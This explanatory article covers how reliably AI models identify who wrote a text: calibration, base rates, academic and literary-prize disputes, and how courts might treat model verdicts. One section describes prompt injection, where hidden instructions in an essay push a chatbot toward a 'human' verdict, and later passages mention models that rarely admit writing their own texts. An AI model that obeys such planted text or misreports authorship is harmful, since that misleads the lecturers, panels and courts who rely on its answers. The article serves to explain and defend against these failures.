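For AI texts, the stated confidence applies to the whole identification, including the exact version. Claude Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 30 percent for 967 of 973 texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It named the right company for all but two, but its other published results imply that it got the exact version right for at most 151. Its typical confidence of 40 percent was therefore much too low for the company and much too high for the version. Gemini 4 Argon gave a confidence of 75 percent or more for nearly all of the same texts, though it named the exact version correctly for at most about a fifth of them.

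The numbers were still useful for ranking. Argon named the right company for 90 percent of the texts where it stated 75 to 85 percent confidence, and for all 118 where it stated 95 percent or more.

The results for human authors cover recent stories, research papers, Reddit comments and public peer reviews. The last column, calculated from the others, compares how often a model states a confidence of 25 percent or more when it names the right author with how often it does so when it names the wrong one.

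| Model | Right name | Average stated confidence | Right when it states 25% or more | Ratio for stating 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% | 86.6% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 76.2% | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 52.8% | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 52.6% | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 52.2% | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 42.8% | 7.4% | 1.4 |

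Fable 5.2 understates its confidence, but its stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones very well. It stated at least 25 percent for a quarter of its answers and was right on only about 7 percent of the rest. DeepSeek was the most confident and the least accurate, and its high confidence was almost no indication that an answer was right. A stated 25 percent from Fable 5.2 is therefore a good reason to take a name seriously, while 80 percent from DeepSeek may not be. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 80 percent confidence in 0.3 percent of its answers, compared with 5.1 percent for DeepSeek.

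A model's familiarity with a person's name is another useful signal. The researchers gave models only a name or username and asked how familiar it was, on a scale from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 named the right author for 40 of 71 stories by writers it had rated 1.5 or higher, but for only one of 135 stories by writers it had rated lower. If one picks a Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it didn't, the identified account has the higher rating about 89 percent of the time. If a chatbot names a student as the writer of an anonymous text, a teacher could ask in a fresh chat how familiar the student's name is. If the model doesn't know the name, the teacher should give the identification very little weight.

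### The same question five times

Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 five times who wrote each of 1,240 Reddit comments. Overall accuracy stayed between 29.9 and 31.1 percent, but the model gave the same name every time for only 404 comments (32.6 percent). It was right in all five runs for 310 comments and wrong in all five for 784, usually giving more than one wrong name. A published accuracy can therefore be stable even though individual answers often change between runs.

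Agreement between runs is itself a kind of confidence. The model gave the same username in all five runs for 404 comments. It was right about 310 of them (77 percent) and wrong about the other 94.

Asking a model again tells you less when the question is "human or AI?", because the strongest models nearly always give the same verdict. In two runs on the same 190 texts, Opus 5.5 changed four verdicts on who wrote the prose, Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol changed two each, and DeepSeek changed 15.

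### Why calibration does not travel

Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 AI-written texts and 1,000 human-written ones. It outputs 90 percent confidence that a text is AI-written for 90 of the AI texts and 10 of the human ones. The model is perfectly calibrated at that level, since 90 of those 100 texts are AI-written. That output occurs for 9 percent of the AI texts and 1 percent of the human texts, so its likelihood ratio is 9.

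A college then uses the model on 1,000 essays, of which 50 are AI-written. If the same rates hold, the model will give a confidence of 90 percent for an average of 4.5 AI essays and 9.5 human ones. Only about 32 percent of the essays given that confidence are AI-written, although the model hasn't changed.

In general, if $p$ is the confidence, $\pi$ the base rate in the test and $\pi'$ the base rate where someone uses the model, the corrected probability $p'$ is given by

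$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to a model that was calibrated on a half-AI test set.

| Stated confidence | 5% AI-written | 20% AI-written | 50% AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 27% | 60% |
| 90% | 32% | 69% | 90% |
| 99% | 84% | 96% | 99% |

The correction assumes that the model recognizes the college's human essays as reliably as those in the test. If the students write more formally than the writers in the test, the ratio of 9 is wrong too. The correction also requires a known base rate. A confidence that a chatbot states in an ordinary conversation usually comes without a test set, so the lecturer cannot correct it. The model may even have already allowed for how common AI essays are, and correcting for the base rate would then count it twice.

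This problem occurred in the tests by Desai and colleagues. On texts by the three big companies' models, Fable 5.2 was right every time it named Anthropic. With texts by the other eight companies' models included, it was right only 51 percent of the times it named Anthropic, because it also attributed many of those texts to Claude.

The result for human authors depends just as much on which writers are tested. On a collection where Fable 5.2 could name about one author in four, it was right 87 percent of the time when it stated at least 25 percent confidence. If it could name only one writer in a hundred, and was still 17 times as likely to state that much confidence when right as when wrong, such answers would be right about 15 percent of the time.

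Even the product through which someone uses a model can affect how often it names an author and how often it is right. The researchers gave Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments, with the same prompt, through the programming interface and through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. It named someone for 480 comments through the interface and was right for 38 percent of those. Through Claude Code it named someone for only 291, mostly because it refused more often, and was right for 50 percent of those.

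Training for better calibration doesn't remove the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested such a method together with a confidence estimate based on agreement among repeated answers. The calibration error fell from about 18 to 10 percentage points on material like the training data, and from 31 to 18 on other material.

### Guessing at facts

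An answer without a number also implies some confidence, especially if the model could have declined to answer. Models differ greatly in how readily they decline. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures this as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined.

In the firm's November results, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy, but it guessed on 59 percent of the questions it didn't get right. That autumn, Artificial Analysis also measured 50 percent for Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Carbon and 4 percent for Argon. Many tests don't penalize wrong answers, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it introduced AA-Omniscience. This is one likely reason for guessing, since a guess on such a test can raise a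 model's score but not lower it.

A model's low rate of guessing at facts is no reason to trust its opinion about who wrote an essay. Argon guessed at facts far less often than Opus 5.5, but when naming human authors it gave a wrong name with at least 80 percent confidence in 3.3 percent of its answers, compared with 0.4 percent for Opus 5.5. The prompts may explain part of the difference between the two tasks, because the authorship prompt told models to give their best answer even when unsure. A model can also be reluctant for reasons unrelated to knowledge, as GPT-5 was when it almost never claimed a text as its own.

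### Whether explanations add evidence

A verdict with reasons and quotations is more persuasive than a bare "yes". The reasons add evidence if someone can check them independently, or if they appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

Some reasons pass the first test. Of 1,559 public peer reviews, 106 cite the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80 percent of those and 17 percent of the rest. If an explanation points to such a citation, an editor can look it up and weigh it without relying on the model's judgment.

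But a model can give true reasons for a wrong answer. Desai and colleagues extracted claims about outside facts from four models' explanations of who had written reviews for a 2020 conference. They had one of the four, Argon, check a sample of the claims with web search, so Argon was partly checking its own work. It found support for 96 percent of the 5,414 claims it could assess, but the four models named the right reviewer for only 5 to 49 percent of the conference's reviews. Most explanations made no claims about outside facts and consisted of observations about the review or speculation about its author.

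The content of a model's explanation can also help a reader judge its answer. Fable 5.2 was right less often when it mentioned a review's form or layout (correlation −0.36), and more often when it mentioned references to earlier work or technical reasoning. An explanation made up of generic remarks is therefore a reason to doubt the answer. Some kinds of generic remark also came with lower stated confidence, so a reader who discounts the answer for both may be counting the same doubt twice.

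None of this requires the stated reasons to have caused the verdict, and there is evidence that they often don't. Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date as proof that a text was too old to be written by AI, but changing the dates made almost no difference to its verdicts. When researchers altered a small Llama model's activations to make it deny writing a text, it gave the style as its reason.

Desai and colleagues also varied how much reasoning GPT-6.1 Sol had to write before its verdict. With definitions of "prose" and "ideas" but no required reasoning, it was right about the prose 88.8 percent of the time and about the ideas 92.0 percent. With structured reasoning, the figures were 88.5 and 96.6 percent. Written reasoning seems to help with ideas, but there is no sign that it helps with prose. Individual verdicts on the prose may still have changed, with improvements and new errors roughly cancelling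 out.

Two models also agree less on their explanations than on their verdicts. Opus 5.5 and Sol reached the same verdict on the prose of 97 percent of 2,854 texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.76 for the evidence they cited and 0.63 for the factors they called decisive. They may have relied on different features, so this doesn't show that either explanation was false. But Sol's agreement with Opus 5.5 that AI wrote an essay doesn't confirm the reason Opus 5.5 gave.

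A lecturer can easily check that a quoted sentence is in the essay. Checking that the sentence points to AI is much harder, because it requires knowing how often people write similar ones. Desai and colleagues note that their catalog of cues describes what models cite, not how reliable the cues are. The catalog lists hedged claims as a sign of AI prose, but universities teach students to hedge.

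## Disputes in universities and publishing, and how parties can distort the answer

### An agriculture class in Texas

In May 2023, Jared Mumm, who taught agricultural sciences at Texas A&M University–Commerce, pasted his students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. According to NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023), he tested each paper twice, and ChatGPT responded that it had written all of them. Mumm gave the whole class an "incomplete", and Inside Higher Ed reported that anyone he judged guilty would get a zero.

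If a model outputs "yes" for every paper, that "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1, and testing each paper twice doesn't change that. Mumm could have checked for this by pasting in an assignment from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT would probably have labeled that as its own work too, as it did with paragraphs the teacher had written on Kant.

The students had better evidence. Some sent in Google Docs timestamps, according to The Hill's *Professor attempts to fail students after falsely accusing them of using ChatGPT* (2023). In a statement, Texas A&M University-Commerce confirmed that several students had been cleared, one had admitted using ChatGPT and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. It also said nobody had failed the class or missed graduation over the issue. That conflicts with Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students* (2023), in which a student's partner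 claimed that the university had temporarily withheld some seniors' diplomas. Mumm later reversed his position, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023).

The one student's admission doesn't show that the test works. ChatGPT gave the same answer about him as about the classmates whom the university cleared, so only his admission distinguished him from them.

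### Granta's question to Claude

Three years later, the literary magazine Granta did something similar with a newer model and a better question. The Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir had won the Caribbean round of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", and Granta had published the story on its website. Readers then claimed that AI had written it. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people adopt AI, ran the story through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged the whole text, according to Boing Boing's *Granta published a likely AI-written story as a prize finalist* (2026).

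Rausing (2026), Granta's publisher, said in a statement that the magazine had shown Claude the story and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude replied at length, concluding that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". But it ended by saying that a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land didn't fit the pattern and might be a "human core". Rausing wrote that perhaps nobody would ever know the answer, and that an AI-generated critique of these writers might itself reflect AI bias.

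Commentators ridiculed the check. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) called it "himself to himself", a phrase from the calypso singer The Mighty Spoiler, and Futurism reported that writers were baffled. The joke works only if Claude wrote the story, which nobody had shown. Granta had asked whether an AI wrote it, and models have since become good at answering that question. Desai and colleagues therefore argue that Granta was "just a few months early" rather than naive.

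They are right about the method, but that doesn't make Granta's answer reliable. The strongest Claude models of that spring identified the source of both ideas and prose for only about 60 percent of texts, and Rausing didn't specify in the statement which version Granta used. The phrase "almost certainly" was not based on a known error rate. The conclusion was also too vague to be much use, because "not produced unaided by a human" is true both of a story that a model generated from scratch and of one whose author had a model fix the commas.

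Some accusers also pointed to Nazir himself. Boing Boing noted that he had little online presence apart from a poetry collection he self-published in 2018 and a LinkedIn profile full of praise for AI. Neither his small online presence nor his praise for AI is much evidence, since most amateur writers have little online presence and plenty of people who praise AI write their own fiction. The poems could have been more useful because they predate ChatGPT. If Pangram flagged them too, it would probably be reacting to his style.

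The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, examined the regional winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), the foundation concluded that none of the winners had used AI to create their stories. Nazir won the overall prize in early July. Granta had meanwhile ended its long partnership with the competition.

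### When drafts and a detector disagree

The same conflict arose that fall over the Caine Prize for African Writing. The Atlantic reported that Pangram had marked all of the winning story, Simbarashe Kundizeza's "The Blue Fighter", as AI-generated, except for an excerpt from another author's poem (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). Kundizeza said the story was entirely his own and drew on his family's life.

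The Caine Prize's trustees ordered interviews with the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator analyzed the metadata of the author's drafts. The prize's *Press* page lists four Word documents with up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The trustees found no evidence of generative AI and confirmed the award in November.

In the test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of 9,687 trusted human texts, so two false alarms about prizewinning stories in one year would be surprising. But Pangram may make more mistakes with literary fiction from Trinidad or Zimbabwe than with the texts in that test, and people choose which stories to check and which results to publish. Drafts are limited evidence too, because editing time shows that someone worked on a file but not where each sentence came from.

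To see how such evidence combines, suppose that 10 percent of entries to some competition are AI-written. A detector's flag favors AI by 1,000 to 1, and drafts like the author's turn up 200 times as often when a person wrote the story unaided. The odds that AI wrote it are then

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 1000\times\frac{1}{200}\approx 0.56$$

which is a probability of about 36 percent. If the flag's ratio for this kind of prose is only 50, the probability drops below 3 percent. All these figures are invented, and a panel that has no real ones can't do the sum. It can still look for more evidence, for example by asking the author to explain how a passage changed between drafts.

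The Caine Prize also stated that AI detection tools alone "are not a reliable basis for determining authorship". This rule is sensible even if detectors are accurate on average, because a prize can usually ask for drafts before it decides. For 2027, the Caine Prize is adding AI declarations, guidance for judges and a published process for handling concerns.

### Dartmouth and Umeå

At Dartmouth College, journalists' use of a detector led to an inquiry, which a committee decided on other evidence. In August 2026, the news site Semafor ran recent newspaper columns through Pangram, which labeled provost Santiago Schnell's column about AI cheating at universities "100% AI-written". The student newspaper, The Dartmouth, checked his other work. Its article *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) reports a median of 96 percent "AI-written" text for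 his 2026 publications. Schnell said that he used AI to write more efficiently, not as a substitute for his own judgment or authorship.

Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) describes the work of a five-member committee appointed by the college's president. The committee relied mainly on publishers' rules, the provost's emails and the logs of the college's own Claude service. It did not use Pangram or any other AI tool to determine what Schnell had done. In the logs for a chemistry article, the committee found that he had asked Claude to correct the manuscript files, revise a figure and write the report that a referee might give. In one message he mentioned having ChatGPT draft a response as well.

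The journal required authors to disclose this kind of use, and he hadn't. He told the president that he had relied on instructions from before 2025, but the committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. When he wrote to the journal in October, he disclosed using ChatGPT but not Claude. A judgment based on the article's style could not have established any of this.

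The committee also found that he had failed to disclose AI use in a column for The Washington Post. It analyzed only writings for which it had logs or messages about his use of AI, so this finding, too, did not rely on a detector alone. The president announced his resignation the next day in Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026).

According to IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns* (2026), the provost's lawyer questioned whether the process was fair. The committee acknowledged that it had little time, reviewed only some of his 30 or more publications and never met him to discuss his AI use. It blamed part of this on his lack of cooperation, since he didn't supply logs from his personal AI accounts. A refusal like that is ambiguous, because an innocent person may also want to keep private chats from an employer.

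Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). She had faced allegations that her book *The AI Paradox* contained invented references and other signs of AI use. She denied fabricating references and said that she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". The dismissal by itself doesn't show what evidence decided the case, since a committee can drop a case because it accepts the explanation, finds the errors too minor or lacks the power to rule on the matter.

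An invented reference is a different kind of evidence from a model's opinion about style, since anyone can check whether the cited work exists. If it doesn't, AI use becomes more likely, though people also garble titles. Evidence of AI use doesn't settle whether the writer broke a rule. University Post reports that in May 2025 a Danish board found a former Copenhagen professor guilty of misconduct for using AI to insert fictitious passages and references into a manuscript. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that the Dutch Council of State cleared a student of fraud even though the thesis contained AI hallucinations, but was less lenient with two others.

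### A rule for universities

Dartmouth's committee adopted a rule for its inquiry that requires evidence beyond a detector. It analyzed a piece of writing only if all of these were true:

- The publisher had a policy that barred AI use or required disclosure.
- Records existed of the provost's use of AI, either in his own messages or in the Claude logs.
- The published text had no disclosure or an incomplete one.

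Even a Pangram score of 100 percent meets none of the three conditions. The rule protects people from false flags, but it treats AI users unequally, because the university can read the logs of its own service but may find no record of what someone did on a private account.

Universities can't apply the rule unchanged to students, because they seldom have logs of a student's chats. They could still open an inquiry because of a flag, but before deciding it, they could require at least one piece of evidence that doesn't come from reading the finished text. A second detector wouldn't count, since it may repeat the first one's mistake.

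Missing drafts shouldn't count for much either. In the earlier example, a flag from a detector with a 5 percent false positive rate left a 68 percent probability that AI wrote the essay. Suppose 80 percent of students who use AI can't produce drafts, but neither can 30 percent of honest ones, because they write in one file and save over it. Missing drafts are then 2.7 times as common among students who use AI as among honest ones, which raises the probability to about 85 percent. If a university expelled every student in this position, about one in seven of them would be honest.

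### Rewriting the text

A person with a stake in the answer can change the text, the question put to the model, or the report of the result. Error rates measured without such interference then no longer apply. An accused writer usually wants the answer "human" and an accuser usually wants "AI", so each one's interference makes the answer they want less reliable.

The obvious way to distort the answer is to rewrite the text. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style harder to recognize while keeping the content. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the author.

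| Texts | Model naming the author | Right name, original | Right name, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | both models | 41% | 15–16% |
| Public peer reviews | both models | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting hid most of the private reviewers whom the models could otherwise name, but it barely protected paper authors, probably because a paper's subject and citations remain when the wording changes. Well-known writers also stayed easy to identify. For 34 stories by writers it knew very well, Opus 5.5 named the author of 32 before rewriting and 27.5 on average after.

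These results are about naming human authors, so they don't show how often a rewritten AI text passes as human. The strict benchmark rule counts a text that a model has rewritten as AI prose, so a reviewer who uses Argon's wording to hide their identity may avoid being named but have the review correctly flagged as AI.

A person can also do the rewriting by hand. In the test by Desai and colleagues, version 4.1 of Pangram flagged 4 percent of the stories that people had written in their own words from a model's plans. Pangram was nearly always right about who wrote the prose, but a university that forbids students to take their ideas from AI could not use that result to detect whether they had.

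An accuser can also use rewriting, by running a student's essay through a chatbot and presenting the output as the student's work. If a detector flags that output, the flag will be correct, but it won't be evidence about the essay the student wrote. A lecturer can cause the same problem unintentionally by pasting a machine translation of the essay into the detector. A university should therefore test the file that the student submitted, and keep an unaltered copy for anyone who wants to repeat the test.

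### Imitating a writer

A model that recognizes a writer's style can sometimes reproduce it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and asked it to write two comments in the style of each. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written the comments.

| Does Opus 5.5 know the account? | Does it identify the real comments? | Accounts named from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
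| Yes | Yes | 74 of 166 (45%) |
| Yes | No | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| No | Yes | 5 of 31 (16%) |
| No | No | 0 of 149 |

For accounts in the top row, the model's answer is poor evidence if someone may be impersonating the user. An impostor who makes two imitations can get at least one attributed to the user by Opus 5.5 for 45 percent of those accounts, and then post that one. Even if Opus 5.5 named the user for every real comment, it would be only about 2.2 times as likely to name the user for a real comment as for such an impostor's attempt.

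This test also concerns human authors, and the same model wrote and judged the comments. The researchers didn't test whether the imitations would fool people who know the user. The bottom row is reassuring for most students, because a model that has never read a person's writing can't imitate it from a name alone. An impostor could supply samples, although Desai and colleagues cite work in which older models such as GPT-4o struggled to imitate everyday writers from a few samples.

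A person can also imitate a model's writing. The teacher who composed a paragraph about Kant made it flat deliberately, and ChatGPT identified it as its own. Someone who wanted to discredit a rival could post such a text under the rival's name.

### Instructions inside the document

A chatbot receives the lecturer's question and the essay as one sequence of tokens. If the essay contains a sentence addressed to the model, such as a request for a certain verdict, the model may follow it as if the lecturer had typed it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A human reader may not see the sentence, because a file can contain text that doesn't show on the page but gets copied with the rest. A trained detector that only outputs a label is less vulnerable, because it isn't built to follow requests.

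A writer can plant a false clue instead of an instruction. An old date in a new essay might sway DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which relied on dates, but dates hardly affected the strongest models.

An instruction like this mainly weakens verdicts that clear someone. Gemini 4 Carbon is normally about 37 times as likely to label a human text "human" as a fully AI-written one. Suppose everyone who submits AI text hides an instruction in it, and this turns half of Carbon's "AI" verdicts on those texts into "human". Carbon would then call about 51 percent of AI texts human, and the ratio would drop from 37 to about 2. The corresponding ratio for an "AI" verdict would only halve, because honest writers have no reason to add such instructions and Carbon would flag their texts as rarely as before.

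The lecturer can reduce the risk by converting the file to plain text and reading exactly what the model will receive. A hidden instruction is worth investigating, but it shows an attempt to influence the model only if the student put it there deliberately. It may have come in with text copied from a template or web page.

### Many tries and one result

An interested party can also leave the document alone and keep asking until the answer suits them. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human texts, the chance of at least one false flag in ten independent tries is

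$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

| Independent tries | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |

Suppose the detector also catches 95 percent of AI texts. A flag from a single test then has a ratio of 19. If the accuser ran ten tests and would have reported any flag, the ratio is only about 2.5, because an AI text would almost certainly produce at least one flag and a human text would do so 40 percent of the time. A reader who learned that the other nine tests returned "human" would rightly take the ten results together as evidence for a human author.

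The accused can also repeat the test until they get the answer they want. If the detector misses 5 percent of AI texts, ten independent tries give a 40 percent chance of at least one "human" verdict. A screenshot of one favorable answer is weak evidence from either side, whether someone posts it online or attaches it to a court filing.

Real tries are not independent, because they concern the same essay. The chance that at least one of ten tries falsely flags it would be 5 percent if all ten shared the same errors, and 50 percent if no two ever erred on the same essay. Repeating one prompt with one strong model should keep the chance near the bottom of that range. Switching between models, prompts and excerpts raises it, and someone looking for a particular answer would make these changes. Even a user with no such aim can shift the answer by rewording the question.

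A user who tests an essay paragraph by paragraph gets many more tries and has a good chance of finding an excerpt that gets the desired label. Short passages are also harder to judge because they contain less information. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14 percent of stories under 500 words and 43 percent of those over 4,000, and Desai and colleagues cite earlier work in which short texts were also harder for AI detectors.

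The account used to ask can also affect the answer. In an early run, the researchers saw Claude Code quote the account holder's email address when attributing a text that person had written. A student who asks a chatbot "Who wrote this?" from their own account may therefore be named as the author for reasons unrelated to style.

A crowd can report detector results selectively without anyone intending it. Readers of a disputed story try different tools, and those whose tool flags the story as AI-written are probably more likely to post the result than those whose tool doesn't. Repeating Islands notes that many people shared detector results about Nazir's story. Nobody can calculate how strong that evidence was without knowing how many other people got "human" and didn't post it.

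An inquiry can avoid most of this by choosing the model version, prompt, text and number of runs before anyone sees a result, and reporting every run. It should also test comparable texts of known origin in the same way, so that both sides can see how often the procedure is wrong.

### Who bears the errors

In 2023, people writing in a second language were at the greatest known risk of having their work mistaken for AI writing. In an experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven detectors misclassified an average of 61 percent of English essays by non-native speakers.

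Results like that now seem very unlikely with the best detectors. In the large 2026 test, Carbon flagged one of the trusted human texts and Pangram flagged none. Those texts include peer reviews and academic papers, many probably written by people who speak English as a second language. Even if second-language writers wrote only 300 of the texts, Carbon flagged at most one of those. But the test doesn't break down the overall rate by first language, and a detector's results on professors' reviews are a poor guide to its results on beginners' essays.

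A student's risk also depends on which model the lecturer uses, because some cheap or outdated models wrongly flag far more human texts than Carbon does.

For many second-language writers, flags that correctly detect AI use may now be a bigger problem than false ones. These writers have more reason than native speakers to ask a model to fix their English, and even light AI editing can trigger a flag. A university that allows language correction but treats every flag as cheating will punish them for something its rules permit.

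Some groups also face more false accusations because people check their writing more often, even if the detector's error rate is the same for everyone. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of human texts in each of two groups of 1,000 honest writers. If people check one text by each writer in the first group and 20 by each writer in the second, they should expect about one false flag in the first group and 20 in the second.

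Mutsaka reports that after the allegations against Kundizeza, some people asked whether accusers were unfairly targeting Black authors. Two cases aren't enough to tell. Finding out would require counting whose stories people check, including all the checks that found nothing.

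## Whether a court should treat the model as a witness or as an instrument

A university or a literary prize can largely choose how to handle a model's answer, but courts have rules of evidence, which differ for people and machines. Lawyers question a witness under oath about what the witness saw or did. For an instrument such as a breath-alcohol tester, they ask how often it gives a wrong reading and whether anyone checked it before use. When a model answers "Yes, I wrote that", the answer has the form of testimony and even resembles a confession, but a program computed it from a text, much as a breath tester computes a number from a sample.

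A US appeals court dealt with a simpler case in 2015. Officers had arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and he said he had been on the Mexican side. One officer had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, and the program had put a marker north of the border. Lizarraga-Tirado objected that the marker was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it states. According to *Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017), the judges accepted that the marker would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand, but treated the program's marker like physical evidence.

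### Whether a machine can testify

Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that this treatment is incomplete. Jurors can look at a bloodstained knife and draw their own conclusions, but the value of a DNA program's match score depends on whether the program is credible. Roth therefore wants courts to test the credibility of such machines, as they do with human witnesses, though partly by other means.

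The philosophers Roth cites only partly support this. Ernest Sosa holds that learning from an instrument is closely related to learning from testimony. But on the "commitment" theory of assertion, people who assert something take responsibility for its truth. By that standard, a model's "I wrote it" is hardly an assertion. Nobody can prosecute a model for perjury, and OpenAI, which could take responsibility for ChatGPT's answers about authorship, tells users not to rely on them.

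One objection to machine testimony is that the real speaker is the programmer. Roth answers that a programmer who designs a machine to report events hasn't witnessed those events. An appeals court reasoned similarly about a device that tests blood for drugs, noting that the technicians could only refer to the data it printed. OpenAI's engineers likewise know nothing about a student's essay they have never read. Another objection is that machines don't think. Roth replies that courts test credibility to help juries decide accurately, and a machine without a mind can mislead a jury too.

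It seems a court should choose whichever tests would expose the model's errors. Before the trial, a model can judge 10,000 texts of known origin, which a human witness can't do. A court that only questioned the model about the disputed text would lose this advantage.

### The confession analogy

Courts give weight to a confession partly because people normally remember what they did and have a strong reason not to admit it falsely. A model in a new chat has no memory of writing the text, and it loses nothing by saying it wrote a student's essay, since the student bears the consequences. "I wrote it" is therefore closer to an accomplice's "we did it together", which incriminates someone else, than to a confession.

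Roth notes that New York doesn't allow a conviction on an accomplice's testimony alone, and that a traditional rule also requires corroboration for confessions. She suggests that courts could require the same for some machines, for example a second opinion from another machine. Such a rule would have ended one New York prosecution before trial, because two DNA programs disagreed about whether the defendant had contributed to a sample. In a dispute about authorship, the corroboration should come from something other than a second language model, because models often make the same mistakes.

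The analogy works better when the company that runs the model is a party to the case. If someone sued OpenAI over a defamatory article, ChatGPT's "I wrote that" would look like an admission by the defendant. Roth accepts that courts might attribute a machine's output to its makers for reasons of fairness. But that would be a decision about who should bear the consequences, and ChatGPT's statement would be no more reliable about where the article came from than in any other case.

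### Perception, memory, sincerity and clarity

Evidence scholars list four ways a human witness can mislead: by misperceiving the event, misremembering it, lying about it or describing it badly. Roth looks for the equivalent weaknesses in machines, and a model that judges who wrote a text has some version of all four.

A model receives only the finished text of an essay, so it is in the position of a handwriting expert, not an eyewitness. It can also receive a bad copy. Roth's example is a thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct, which measures correctly but misleads anyone who wants to know how warm the room is. Similarly, in 2023, stray characters in human-written news articles apparently led GPT-4 to call the articles AI-written.

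Roth writes that machines don't suffer memory loss, but a language model in a new chat normally has no memory of the writing. Questioning might help a witness recover some detail of a forgotten event, but it can't help the model recover a memory it doesn't have. If the model can search past chats, the court should look at the chat itself.

Roth asks whether a machine's design makes it give false reports. A court can answer that without settling whether models have beliefs and intentions, which sincerity in the ordinary sense requires. Volkswagen engineers, for example, programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests. Nobody has shown that an AI company designed a model to give false reports about authorship, but some models almost never identify a text as their own, even when they wrote it, and training may be the reason. A company that faces a lawsuit over a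 harmful text would also benefit if its model denied writing it.

Unclear expression may be the most common of these weaknesses. Roth imagines an eyewitness who is "damn sure" about a suspect and who would explain, if asked, that this means about 80 percent. Jurors who never hear the explanation might take it to mean 99 percent. "Almost certain" from a chatbot is also unclear, and asking for a percentage doesn't solve the problem, because 25 percent from one model can be stronger evidence than 80 percent from another. Someone has to test how often the model is right when it uses those words.

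### Cross-examining a suggestible model

In Saratoga County, New York, a judge questioned a chatbot almost as if it were a witness. An expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation. According to the law firm Bracewell (2025), the court entered its own prompts and got three different answers, none of which matched the expert's figure. The court also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable. Copilot replied that experts should always verify its answers before anyone used them in court. ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* contrasted this reply with the expert's trust in the tool.

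Repeating the calculation tested Copilot, because it showed that the answer was unstable. Asking Copilot about its reliability did not test it, because Copilot would probably have given the same advice about a correct calculation. Its reply therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1. A lawyer who gets ChatGPT to concede that it can't recognize its own writing learns equally little, because ChatGPT has conceded this to a user while also claiming to have written texts.

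Cross-examiners rely on leading questions, which work well on people who know the facts and are hiding them. With a model, the question itself can produce the answer. In the earlier invented example, the model claims 90 percent of its own texts when asked "You wrote this, didn't you?" and 22 percent when asked "You didn't write this, did you?" For other people's texts, the figures are 57 and 3 percent. If each side asks its preferred question about the same text, and the model's underlying score for that text doesn't change, both sides get the answer they want for 68 percent of the model's own texts (90 minus 22) and 54 percent of the others (57 minus 3). The change of answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favor of the model having written the text, although a jury might see it as a witness breaking down.

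Roth later argued in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that the American rules offer too few ways to examine sources whose flaws cross-examination can't expose. Testing a language model would reveal more than questioning it. The opposing lawyer could submit texts of known origin under the same conditions, or change one feature of the disputed text, such as a date, and see whether the model's answer changes.

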